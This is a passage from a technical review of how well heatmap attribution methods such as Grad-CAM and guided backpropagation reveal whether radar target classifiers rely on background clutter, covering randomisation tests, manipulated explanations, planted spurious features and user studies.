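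$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{strong}}}{n_{\text{weak}}}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs of each kind. With equal numbers and $K = 3$, this is about 10%, and with $K = 10$ about 3%. Whatever was strong in the last intact layer will therefore probably still be strong in the map. Ground covers most of a radar chip, so the weak inputs may outnumber the strong ones. With 24 times as many, the probability rises to about a third for $K = 3$, but the ground's contribution would then be spread so thinly that it would hardly show in the colours.

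Binder and colleagues illustrated this by applying layer-wise relevance propagation to VGG-16 on photographs. When they randomised all layers above the twelfth, many outlines remained in the heatmaps. The surface of a lake and an area of grass had low relevance before and after. A dark background in a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to ignore it, because the same area can be dark when the upper layers are random. In radar images, speckle gives grass more texture than a lake, so the effect may be smaller for grass.

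### Disagreement over the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the results of randomisation tests depend on the images used. A handwritten digit, for example, is the only thing in its image, so a random network may respond to it because there is nothing else to respond to. The trained network should respond to the digit too, and the two networks' maps will then be similar even if the attribution method works perfectly.

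One set of tests used tasks in which a trained network had to ignore something that a random one would not. In the first task, the network had to say whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In the second, some of the digits had a rectangle or circle added, and one network had to identify the digit and another the shape. In the third, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed. Their maps for the trained networks highlighted the object that mattered and looked clearly different from their maps for the random networks.

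Guided backpropagation can therefore respond to what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps from visual examples, but they knew which object was relevant, so their judgement is more convincing than the usual inspection by eye. The finding is less useful for reviewing a classifier trained on MSTAR, because each chip shows a single vehicle centred on open ground. These chips are more like the digits on which the method failed than the paired photographs on which it passed. A fairer test for radar would put two vehicles in each chip and train the network to name only one.

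The measures of similarity have problems of their own. Binder and colleagues point out that SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch (how far they rise and fall together), $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. The covariance of two unrelated patches of noise is about zero, which brings the whole factor close to zero. A method that produced fresh random numbers for every map would thus get a nearly perfect result. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, so part of their good result may come from the noise.

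Binder and colleagues also found that the randomisation test disagreed with a removal test. They took the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph, replaced them one after another with a blurred copy, and recorded how the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than these three in the randomisation test. Binder and at least three of the co-authors had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their argument about noise holds regardless because it is mathematical.

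A good score on the removal test does not show that guided backpropagation can find spurious features. In most photographs the network relies on the main object, so a method that only traces the object, as an edge detector might, would choose good regions to remove and score well. If a classifier relied on grass, the same method would still trace the tank rather than the grass.

Another difficulty is that scrambling a layer may leave a network's output largely unchanged. Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. After Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of ResNet-34, its class scores still correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar. They conclude that the test can show whether scrambling affects a map at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

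### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the weight randomisation test. They recommend randomising the layers from the input upwards, or all at once, because lower layers left intact preserve features of the image. They also advise against taking absolute values of the attributions, and against rescaling each map by its own minimum and maximum, which vary almost arbitrarily between methods.

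Their first revised test reduces noise by averaging the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each image before the comparison. Gradient methods then did worse, as expected from Binder's argument, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest SSIM difference between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18. The reduction is small, so noise seems to explain only part of the difference between methods.

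The second test avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attributions in a map into bins and calculates the entropy $\xi$, which is high when the values spread over many bins. The result is the relative increase after scrambling the whole network:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\text{scrambled}) - \xi(\text{original})}{\xi(\text{original})}$$

A positive value means that the map became more disordered, as expected when the network has lost everything it learned. But the bins only count how many pixels have each value, not where those pixels are. If scrambling moved an otherwise identical highlight from the grass to the hull, $q$ would be zero, even though a reviewer looking for reliance on the background would care about that movement.

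Recent studies still get different answers from different measures. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on medical images, reports that the maps built into its network had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals after full scrambling, where 1 would mean the same pattern. However, the rank correlation was negative, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 10.9%, against 10% expected by chance. The measures disagreed in a similar way for RISE. Cosine similarity is nearly always high for smooth maps with only positive values. If every value lies between 0.5 and 0.6, even two unrelated maps will score above 0.99. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) likewise found more similarity with ordinary (Pearson) correlation than with rank correlation. A claim that a method "passed" is therefore of little use unless it comes with the measure used and how signs were treated.

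### Object detectors

The network's design can matter as much as the attribution method. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested three detectors trained on everyday photographs. They applied guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image. After scrambling all the weights, they scored the maps for 15 images on six criteria, such as whether the map behaved like an edge detector or contained regular artefacts. A higher score means the map responded more to the scrambling.

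| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The smoothed versions got the same scores. With Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern that was unrelated to the image and raised the SSIM. It got a perfect score with EfficientDet-D0 because that detector has no ReLUs. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only in how it treats ReLUs, so here the two methods produced the same map.

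Padmanabhan and colleagues give inconsistent verdicts. They write in one place that every method passed, because all the maps changed to some degree, and in another that only EfficientDet-D0 passed. The test used 15 images and scores given by eye, so the figures are best taken as a reason to repeat the test for each combination of network and method.

For the label test, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained SSD on sonar images of underwater rubbish, shuffling the labels and adding noise to the object positions. This is the closest of these experiments to radar because sonar also forms images from echoes. None of the methods failed, but for some objects the maps differed only in texture and attribution strength. Software usually rescales a heatmap to fill its range of colours, so a reviewer would not see a difference in strength. They suggest testing each class separately, which makes sense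 for radar too, since networks trained on MSTAR depend on clutter much more for some vehicles than for others.

### Why passing is not enough

A method that ignores the weights cannot reveal what a network has learned, so failing a well-designed test is a good reason to reject it. Passing is much weaker evidence that a method is reliable, because even random noise passes. Grad-CAM passed although it also highlights parts of an image that the network cannot use, and the plain gradient passed although it can miss a feature once the score has levelled off.

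Telling a trained network from a scrambled one is also much easier than the reviewer's task. A scrambled network cannot recognise anything, whereas the reviewer has to distinguish between two working classifiers with nearly the same accuracy, one relying on the hull and the other on the grass. A heatmap could change completely when the network is scrambled and still look the same for both classifiers.

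Randomisation tests on radar target classifiers are rare. Klotz and colleagues treat randomisation as one of five standard kinds of metric for explanations of aerial and satellite images. The Chinese paper *面向SAR图像目标分类的CNN模型可视化方法*, on visualising networks that classify targets in SAR images, includes a "sanity check" of CS-CAM, its own heatmap method. No published study seems to have applied both of Adebayo's tests to several attribution methods on a radar classifier. The Sandia team ran a related check by comparing maps for different classes without changing the network's weights.

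Such a study would need little more than a trained network, a set of chips and a few hours of computing. It should compare signed maps, scramble the network several times, and include a control that uses no network, which for radar would most obviously be the chip itself with its brightest pixels highlighted. If a heatmap from a scrambled network matches this control about as well as it matches the trained network's map, most of its content probably comes from the radar echoes.

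### Changing the map without changing the answer

In the manipulation experiments, the heatmap changes while the network's outputs stay the same. This can be done on purpose, but it can also happen by accident, as the constant-shift experiment showed when two equivalent networks got different maps.

One kind of manipulation alters the image. Adebayo and colleagues cite Ghorbani and colleagues, who showed that altering the input can change an explanation in unintended ways. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues changed explanations by altering images in ways a person would hardly notice, while the network's output stayed nearly constant.

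The other kind alters the network. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) describes two forms that Heo and colleagues demonstrated. Active fooling makes the maps for one class resemble those for another, and passive fooling makes the map meaningless whatever the image shows. Viering and colleagues also altered networks to produce misleading Grad-CAM maps, with almost no effect on accuracy.

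| What someone changes | Access needed | Heatmaps affected |
|---|---|---|
| An input image | The image before it reaches the classifier, and usually knowledge of the network | Those of the altered image |
| The network | The training process or the stored weights | Potentially all |
| The preprocessing or the baseline | The software that prepares images or draws maps | Potentially all |

Altering the network is a greater concern for a reviewer than altering radar images. The developer who wants approval already has the access needed to alter the network, as would a subcontractor or anyone able to replace the stored weights. Altering images one by one is harder because it generally requires breaking into the radar system or its data link.

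Piland and colleagues measured the effect of passive fooling, first on the task of distinguishing real irises from six other classes, including printed photographs and patterned contact lenses. Networks trained with regions that people had marked as important reached 97.2% accuracy, and those trained to give misleading maps reached 97.7%. In the second group, the Grad-CAM highlight had moved to the edge of the image, away from the features that experts consider relevant. A reviewer who checked only the accuracy or individual classifications would not have noticed the problem.

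They then gave four networks for everyday photographs brief further training to make their maps misleading. The table gives the average squared difference between the maps before and after this training, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. A value of 0.25 means that pixels typically differ by half the scale.

| Method | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
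| HiResCAM | 0.134 | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.083 |
| Score-CAM | 0.166 | 0.156 | 0.066 | 0.110 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.173 |
| DiffGradCAM (mean) | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM++ (mean) | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

HiResCAM's heatmaps changed about as much as Grad-CAM's on most of the networks, so the method's mathematical guarantee, which covers only positions in the last grid, did not make them more stable.

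These numbers may overstate the deception, because further training can change what a network uses, and a faithful map would then change too. Piland and colleagues did not compare the altered networks with networks given the same amount of ordinary training, and they compared accuracy on the iris task but not on the photographs.

### Defences

DiffGradCAM is a proposed defence as well as the title of the paper. Ordinary Grad-CAM explains the score of one class, but the final probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With three vehicles, scores of 5, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 105, 102 and 101. A map of one score can therefore reflect something that has no effect on the answer. DiffGradCAM explains the gap between the chosen class and its competitors instead:

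$$\Delta_c = y_c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \ne c} y_j$$

Here $y_c$ is the score of the chosen class and $C$ is the number of classes. Anything added equally to every score cancels out. Piland and colleagues also tried only the strongest competitor, or an average that gives stronger competitors more weight, but the plain average was usually the most stable.

On three of the four networks, this reduced the change in the map by more than half compared with Grad-CAM, but it gave no improvement on ConvNeXt. The older Grad-CAM++ did nearly as well as its modified version throughout, so a reviewer could get most of the benefit from existing software. On unmanipulated networks, DiffGradCAM gave nearly the same maps as Grad-CAM, so it has the same weaknesses, including the coarse grid.

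Dombrowski and colleagues traced the problem with altered images to how sharply a network's output curves around an image, and proposed smoothing the output. This agrees with Günther and colleagues' finding that gradients become informative only when there is a limit on how fast they can change.

A reviewer can also test the network without using the map. Piland and colleagues consider tests that add or delete pixels unsuitable for measuring this kind of manipulation, because the manipulation preserves the network's answers on normal images and changes only the explanation. But a test that removes regions chosen without the map is harder to defeat. If a developer had trained a classifier to highlight the hull while relying on the grass, swapping the grass would still lower its accuracy. The reviewer would need the network and suitable chips, and would have to keep the choice of replacement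 backgrounds secret from the developer.

### Finding reflectors attached to a vehicle

A study of attacks on radar classifiers shows how an imperfect heatmap might still be useful. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) uses MSTAR chips to which an attacker has added the echoes of a few scatterers, small objects on the vehicle that reflect radar differently from its surface. The accuracy of three ordinary classifiers fell from 97–98% to 38–48% with one scatterer, and to 8–17% with three. The changes to the images are hard to notice by eye.

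Ye and colleagues used Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight is a range of likely values instead of one fixed number. The software draws a set of weights, classifies the chip, and repeats this $T$ times. If $p_i$ is the list of class probabilities from run $i$, the uncertainty is

$$I = H\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} H(p_i)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability. If half the runs are certain of a T72 and half are certain of a T62, $I$ is high, because the runs contradict each other. If every run gives the two tanks 50% each, $I$ is zero. A chip unlike the training data tends to produce contradictions, so a high value triggers an alarm.

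With the false-alarm rate limited to 10%, the system caught between 66% and 86% of the altered chips. At 20%, it caught between 81% and 92%. Half of the test chips were altered, far more than one would expect in use. If one chip in a hundred were altered, only about 8% of alarms would be genuine, even with the best result at the 10% limit.

After an alarm, a heatmap shows the operator where the scatterers might be. Ye and colleagues averaged guided backpropagation maps over the different sets of weights, reduced the values of pixels on which the maps disagreed, and kept only the highest-scoring pixels. The table gives the percentage of scatterers identified from these pixels. LConvNet is a larger version of A-ConvNet.

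| Scatterers per chip | Pixels highlighted | A-ConvNet | AlexNet | LConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 54.7% | 63.8% | 73.6% |
| 1 | 50 | 81.3% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 2 | 10 | 37.5% | 33.5% | 50.5% |
| 2 | 50 | 63.9% | 64.2% | 77.9% |
| 3 | 10 | 28.0% | 23.5% | 36.3% |
| 3 | 50 | 55.2% | 54.9% | 67.0% |

With 50 highlighted pixels, less than 1% of the 88-pixel-wide chip, the maps located between 54.9% and 90.7% of the scatterers. Unlike in most heatmap studies, the researchers knew where the cause of the error was, which is an important advantage. An operator could use such a map as a list of places to inspect without accepting it as an explanation of the whole decision.

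Some of this success could be due to chance, however, because the scatterers are always on the vehicle. Suppose the vehicle covers 648 pixels, each scatterer covers nine, and one highlighted pixel is enough to count a scatterer as identified. Then 50 random points on the vehicle would hit about half of the scatterers. Ye and colleagues do not define when a scatterer counts as identified, so the chance rate could be much lower.

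Guided backpropagation is also a questionable choice, since it failed Adebayo's tests. An attacker may well make the scatterers bright, so a map that simply traced bright points would find many of them. Ye and colleagues report no comparison with the 50 brightest pixels of each chip. Averaging over many sets of weights might make the map depend more on the network, but only a randomisation test would show whether it does.

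The maps always highlight the chosen number of pixels, even after a false alarm, when there is nothing to find. They might still save an operator time if checking 50 pixels is quick. The experiment does not show whether the maps would reveal a classifier's reliance on the ground, because every scatterer was on the vehicle, where even a misleading map would probably highlight pixels. Placing some scatterers on the grass would let the experiment address that question.

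## Experiments with planted spurious features, and with people reading the maps

A researcher who plants a spurious feature in the training images knows what the network is likely to rely on, and can check whether a heatmap highlights it. The researcher can also show the heatmaps to people who don't know about the feature and see whether they notice it.

### Wolves, horses and aeroplanes

The best-known success comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two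 mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier at this point, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After seeing LIME explanations of the same ten predictions, only three students trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

The change is large, but this was an easy test. Nearly half the students had suspected the snow without any explanation, and the two mistakes made it easy to spot. The students also saw the photographs a second time, which may have helped by itself.

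Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the experiment with separate groups. Online participants studied photographs with the classifier's answers, then tried to predict its answers to new photographs without a heatmap. One group never saw heatmaps. Another saw maps of the most eye-catching areas, which did not come from the classifier, to check whether any coloured overlay would make people pay more attention. After three rounds of training, participants predicted correctly 62.9% of the time without maps and 61.4% with maps of eye-catching areas. They reached 84.1% with Grad-CAM and about 78% with occlusion and with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. This is good evidence that heatmaps can help people discover that a classifier relies on the background, at least when the background is snow.

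Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a test closer to a reviewer's choice between two classifiers, although it used text. One classifier scored 94.0% on its test set but only 57.3% on newly collected websites, because it had learned from author names and message headers. The other scored 88.6% on the test set and 69.0% on the new websites. Most people who compared explanations of the two picked the one that did better on the new websites, whereas choosing by test score would have favored the other. The explanations were lists of words, and it is easy to see that an author's name should not decide what a text is about.

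*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a horse classifier that had learned a spurious feature nobody had planted. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The classifier was an older type of model, not a neural network, and was trained on a public collection of photographs. It scored 80.5% on horses in average precision, a common accuracy measure, while a neural network scored 81.6%. Despite the similar scores, maps from layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network but a copyright tag in the bottom left corner for the older classifier.

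Researchers had widely used the collection for testing without noticing that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the picture as a horse. These edits established that the tag highlighted by the heatmap affected the classification.

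The neural network had also learned a spurious feature. It accepted only square images, so software padded the others by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane images the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network learned to use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which sorts a whole dataset's heatmaps into groups of similar ones for a person to examine. Changing the padding method had a strong effect on the network's output.

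They also divided the average positive attribution per pixel outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. A high ratio means that the classifier relies mostly on context. The ratio corrects for the size of the box, but it can hide reliance on a large background. For example, if positive attribution on a 128 × 128-pixel radar chip were split equally between a 648-pixel vehicle and everything else, the ratio would be only 0.04.

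### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

In all these cases, the people looking at the maps either knew what was wrong or could recognise it immediately. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked what happens when the reader does not know what to look for, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). Adebayo also led the 2018 randomisation tests.

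The networks in the 2022 study estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. In each task, the researchers altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital's tag, adding a pair of vertical stripes, or blurring the background. In the bone-age task, for example, the tag appeared on every training image from the pre-puberty class.

To verify that a network relied on the planted feature, the researchers added the feature to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. They then counted how often the network's answer changed to the class linked with the feature. They classed a network as faulty if this rate was above 85%, and as sound if it was below 10% for every class and all three features.

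They then compared heatmaps using SSIM, which is 1 for identical images. Three measures cover different situations:

- Known-feature detection compares a faulty network's map of an image containing the planted feature with an ideal map that highlights only that feature. A high score is good.
- Cause for concern compares the maps that a faulty and a sound network give for an image without the feature. A high score is bad, because someone who saw only such images would have no warning.
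- False alarm compares the two networks' maps for an image with the feature. A high score is bad here too. A variant compares the sound network's map with the ideal map for the faulty one.

The table gives the scores for bone age.

| Measure | Planted feature | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-feature detection | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
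| Known-feature detection | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| False alarm, ideal map | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the image, and results for the stripe were similar. None did so for the blur, where detection scores were between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three tasks. But the appendix lists another set of bone-age scores for the blur, apparently for the same comparison with the ideal map, and these range from 0.49 to 0.92. The paper does not explain the difference.

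The way maps are scored may also explain part of the gap between the tag and the blur. The ideal map for a tag is blank except in one small area, so any map that is blank nearly everywhere will match most of it. Because the ideal map for the blur covers the whole background, even a faithful map would get a low score if the network recognised the blur from a few places where sharp edges are missing and the map highlighted only those places.

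The false alarms are a serious problem for a reviewer, because a sound network's map often highlighted the tag even though adding the tag rarely changed that network's answer. For dog breeds, the plain gradient's map from a sound network resembled the ideal map slightly more (0.76) than the map from a faulty network did (0.71). The mostly blank ideal map may have raised both scores, but the plain gradient clearly did not separate the two networks on this measure. Guided backpropagation was best at finding the tag but also had the highest false-alarm scores, as expected of a method whose maps depend more on the image than on the network.

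### Do the maps change when the feature is absent?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that the maps give no sign of an unknown tag or stripe when the image does not contain it. This conclusion fits poorly with their own similarity scale, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. For the tag, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three tasks, so maps from faulty and sound networks looked rather different even on images without a tag. Only guided backpropagation, which scored 0.64 to 0.75, supports the conclusion directly.

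A difference between maps does not necessarily reveal the fault. Two sound networks that start from different random weights may also give maps with a similarity of only 0.37. Adebayo and colleagues could have measured this, since they trained five networks of each kind, but the published tables do not report it. Without that figure, the scores do not show whether the planted feature changed the maps at all. A reviewer would also have only one network's maps, and would have to recognise that something was wrong without a sound network for comparison.

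### Readers with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues therefore also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They told some of the participants about possible spurious features. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

One group saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. A second saw scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as a hospital tag, that the user defines with example images. A third saw the training images that most influenced each answer, and a control group saw only the classifier's answers. The table gives the median recommendations.

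| Explanation | Sound classifier, not told | Sound classifier, told | Faulty classifier, not told | Faulty classifier, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who had not been warned did not conclusively reject the faulty classifier with any method, and among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group did. Without a warning, however, people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty classifier 3, while those who saw only its answers rated it 4, a difference the researchers mark as statistically significant. The sound classifier's rating stayed at 4 with the same maps. Such maps might therefore make a reviewer less confident in a faulty classifier without leading them to reject it.

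Whether people recommend a model also depends on both whether they notice a spurious feature and whether they mind it. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report that participants in their pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo's participants may likewise have noticed the planted feature and recommended the classifier anyway.

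Sixt and colleagues created pictures of two imaginary animals that differed mainly in the position of their legs. Colour and the shape of the body blocks were also linked to the class. After studying explanations, participants decided which of five attributes mattered to the network. The analysis covered 192 of the 240 people who took part.

| Explanation | All five attributes correct on average | Colour correct |
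|---|---|---|
| Pictures sorted by the network's score | 80.8% | 59.2% |
| Pictures altered to change the network's answer | 84.5% | 82.3% |
| Example pictures with highlighted regions | 32.2% | 32.2% |

Guessing would have given 50%. The highlighted regions represented concepts that software had found inside the network. Like ordinary heatmaps, they could not show whether an animal's colour or its shape mattered, because both occupy the same pixels. One participant complained that every picture had at least the entire animal highlighted. Sorting pictures by score worked much better and needed no access to the network's internals, though it revealed the colour to only 59% of participants. *Two4Two* (2021) reports an earlier pilot with 30 people, in which a similar display of examples revealed a colour bias to 43% and a rotation bias to 47%.

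Colin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ordinary heatmaps. They asked people to predict how a network would classify kit foxes and red foxes, a pair it often confused. None of the six attribution methods helped significantly. After three rounds, participants were right 58.8% of the time without maps and 54.1% with Grad-CAM, which had helped a lot with wolves and huskies. Their explanation is that a map shows where the important features are but not what they are. For example, it can highlight an ear without showing whether its length, width or outline matters. Across their experiments, maps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike. A method's score on the deletion test, a standard measure of faithfulness, did not predict whether people would find it useful.

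Professional experience may not solve the problem either. The Hospitalist reports a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from nine case descriptions. All of them saw an AI system's predictions, and 226 also saw explanations. Some of the models were deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models made clinicians less accurate, and the explanations did not help them recover, even though they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. A reviewer examining the classifier itself has more reason to be suspicious than a clinician making a diagnosis, but these clinicians were looking at the kind of image they use at work.

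Heatmaps may add little when no bias has been planted. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant.

### Software as the reader

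People may miss a spurious feature because the heatmap contains no sign of it, or because they cannot see it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, separated these possibilities by replacing the human reader with a classifier.

The researchers used computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. The planted feature was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole picture. For each feature, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier to distinguish the two kinds of network, using explanations from 140 of them. The explainer divergence score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks, where guessing gives 50%. The table shows the results for integrated gradients. The columns headed "no sign expected" cover pictures that lacked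 the planted feature and belonged to classes unconnected with it.

| Planted feature | Flat shapes, all pictures | Flat shapes, no sign expected | 3D shapes, all pictures | 3D shapes, no sign expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

These results appear to contradict Adebayo's because the two studies measured different things. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar two maps look and whether people reject a classifier after seeing its maps. Cardozo and colleagues measured whether the maps contain any difference that software can learn to use. They acknowledge that people often can't see this difference, which fits Adebayo's user study.

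"Unknown" also means different things in the two studies. Cardozo's classifier had learned from 70 faulty networks with the same planted feature, so it only had to recognise that feature's effects in new networks. A reviewer who does not know the feature cannot train such a classifier. A harder and more relevant test would be to train the classifier on networks with the stripe and then use it on networks with the noise.

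The near-perfect scores for the 3D shapes are suspicious for another reason. A faithful map should show no sign of the planted feature in pictures where none is expected. When Cardozo and colleagues tested an idealised heatmap on flat shapes, the classifier did no better than chance on such pictures. With the real maps of the 3D shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time. It had probably learned to recognise some general trace that training on altered pictures leaves in a network. Such a trace could be useful for screening networks, but not for identifying or locating the spurious feature.

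Cardozo and colleagues also found a fault in the older measures by testing them on heatmaps of random noise, which contain no information about any network. These heatmaps had a cause-for-concern score of 0.996, compared with 0.991 for the idealised heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues had reported a similarity below 0.001 for two random images, so the two studies' SSIM scores cannot be compared directly.

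The small constant in the SSIM formula may be responsible. For images with brightness from 0 to 1, this constant is usually 0.0009. If two unrelated maps vary only slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.001, the factor that compares their patterns is

$$\frac{0 + 0.0009}{0.000001 + 0.000001 + 0.0009} \approx 0.998$$

The maps then score as almost identical, although they have nothing in common. Stretching each map to the full brightness range first would give a factor near zero. An SSIM score for heatmaps therefore means little unless the researchers report how they scaled the maps.

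### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

A heatmap can also miss a planted feature because the image being explained does not contain it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch. Grad-CAM did not reveal this on a misclassified test image without the patch. A method that traced the decision back to the training images, and then to the pixels in them, did highlight the patch. A developer could use this method on a radar classifier, but a reviewer would need access to the training data.

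Most earlier experiments compared networks that relied strongly on a planted feature with networks that ignored it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varies this reliance by planting the feature at four rates. As the rate increases, a network depends less on the real contents of the image, and its accuracy on unaltered images falls. The attribution given to the real contents should fall along with accuracy. For the paper's proposed method, the correlation between the two was 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes, where 1 is a perfect linear relation.

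This result is promising, and a graded test is more realistic for radar because a classifier is likely to use both the vehicle and the ground. However, a correlation shows only that attribution rises and falls with reliance across a series of networks. A reviewer with one network would also need to know how much attribution is normal.

Other recent work computes statistics over a whole dataset instead of inspecting single maps, which reduces the risk of choosing a few convenient examples. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides every image into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and compares the rankings of three models. It then tests whether the models really differ with a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

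*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that averaging maps over a dataset works best when the spurious feature is always in the same place. The paper instead sorts the maps into groups with recurring patterns and checks whether changing the highlighted regions inside the network affects its performance. Averaging by position would at least separate the central vehicle from the surrounding ground in MSTAR, but the vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are off-centre, so each block would contain a vehicle in some chips and ground in others.

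### From planted features to radar clutter

These experiments used photographs, X-rays and computer-generated pictures, so applying their results to radar is partly guesswork. The ground in a radar chip is more like Adebayo's blur than like the tag. A tag has an outline and a fixed place, and people recognize it as soon as it is highlighted, whereas the brightness and texture that make MSTAR's clutter informative are properties of the whole background. A heatmap of this clutter may be diffuse, and most readers would see nothing unusual in highlighted grass.

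In one respect, though, radar is easier than the blur experiments suggest. A reviewer mainly wants to know whether the network uses the ground, and for that it may be enough to know which pixels it uses. The students in the husky experiment did not need to know whether the classifier used the snow's colour or its smoothness, because they knew that nothing about snow makes an animal a wolf. But a radar classifier can legitimately use pixels outside the hull, such as those in the vehicle's shadow. The reader therefore has to judge what the network is using there, and Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps lack this information.

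The reviewer is also likely to have images that contain the spurious feature, since the clutter linked to a T72 appears in both the training and test chips. The problem of the missing sheep patch therefore does not arise. However, MSTAR does not include images of the same vehicle on different ground, so a reviewer could examine hundreds of maps with some highlighting on the grass and have no example of what a sound classifier's maps look like. The false-alarm scores are probably the most relevant warning here, since sound networks also produced maps that highlighted the planted feature.

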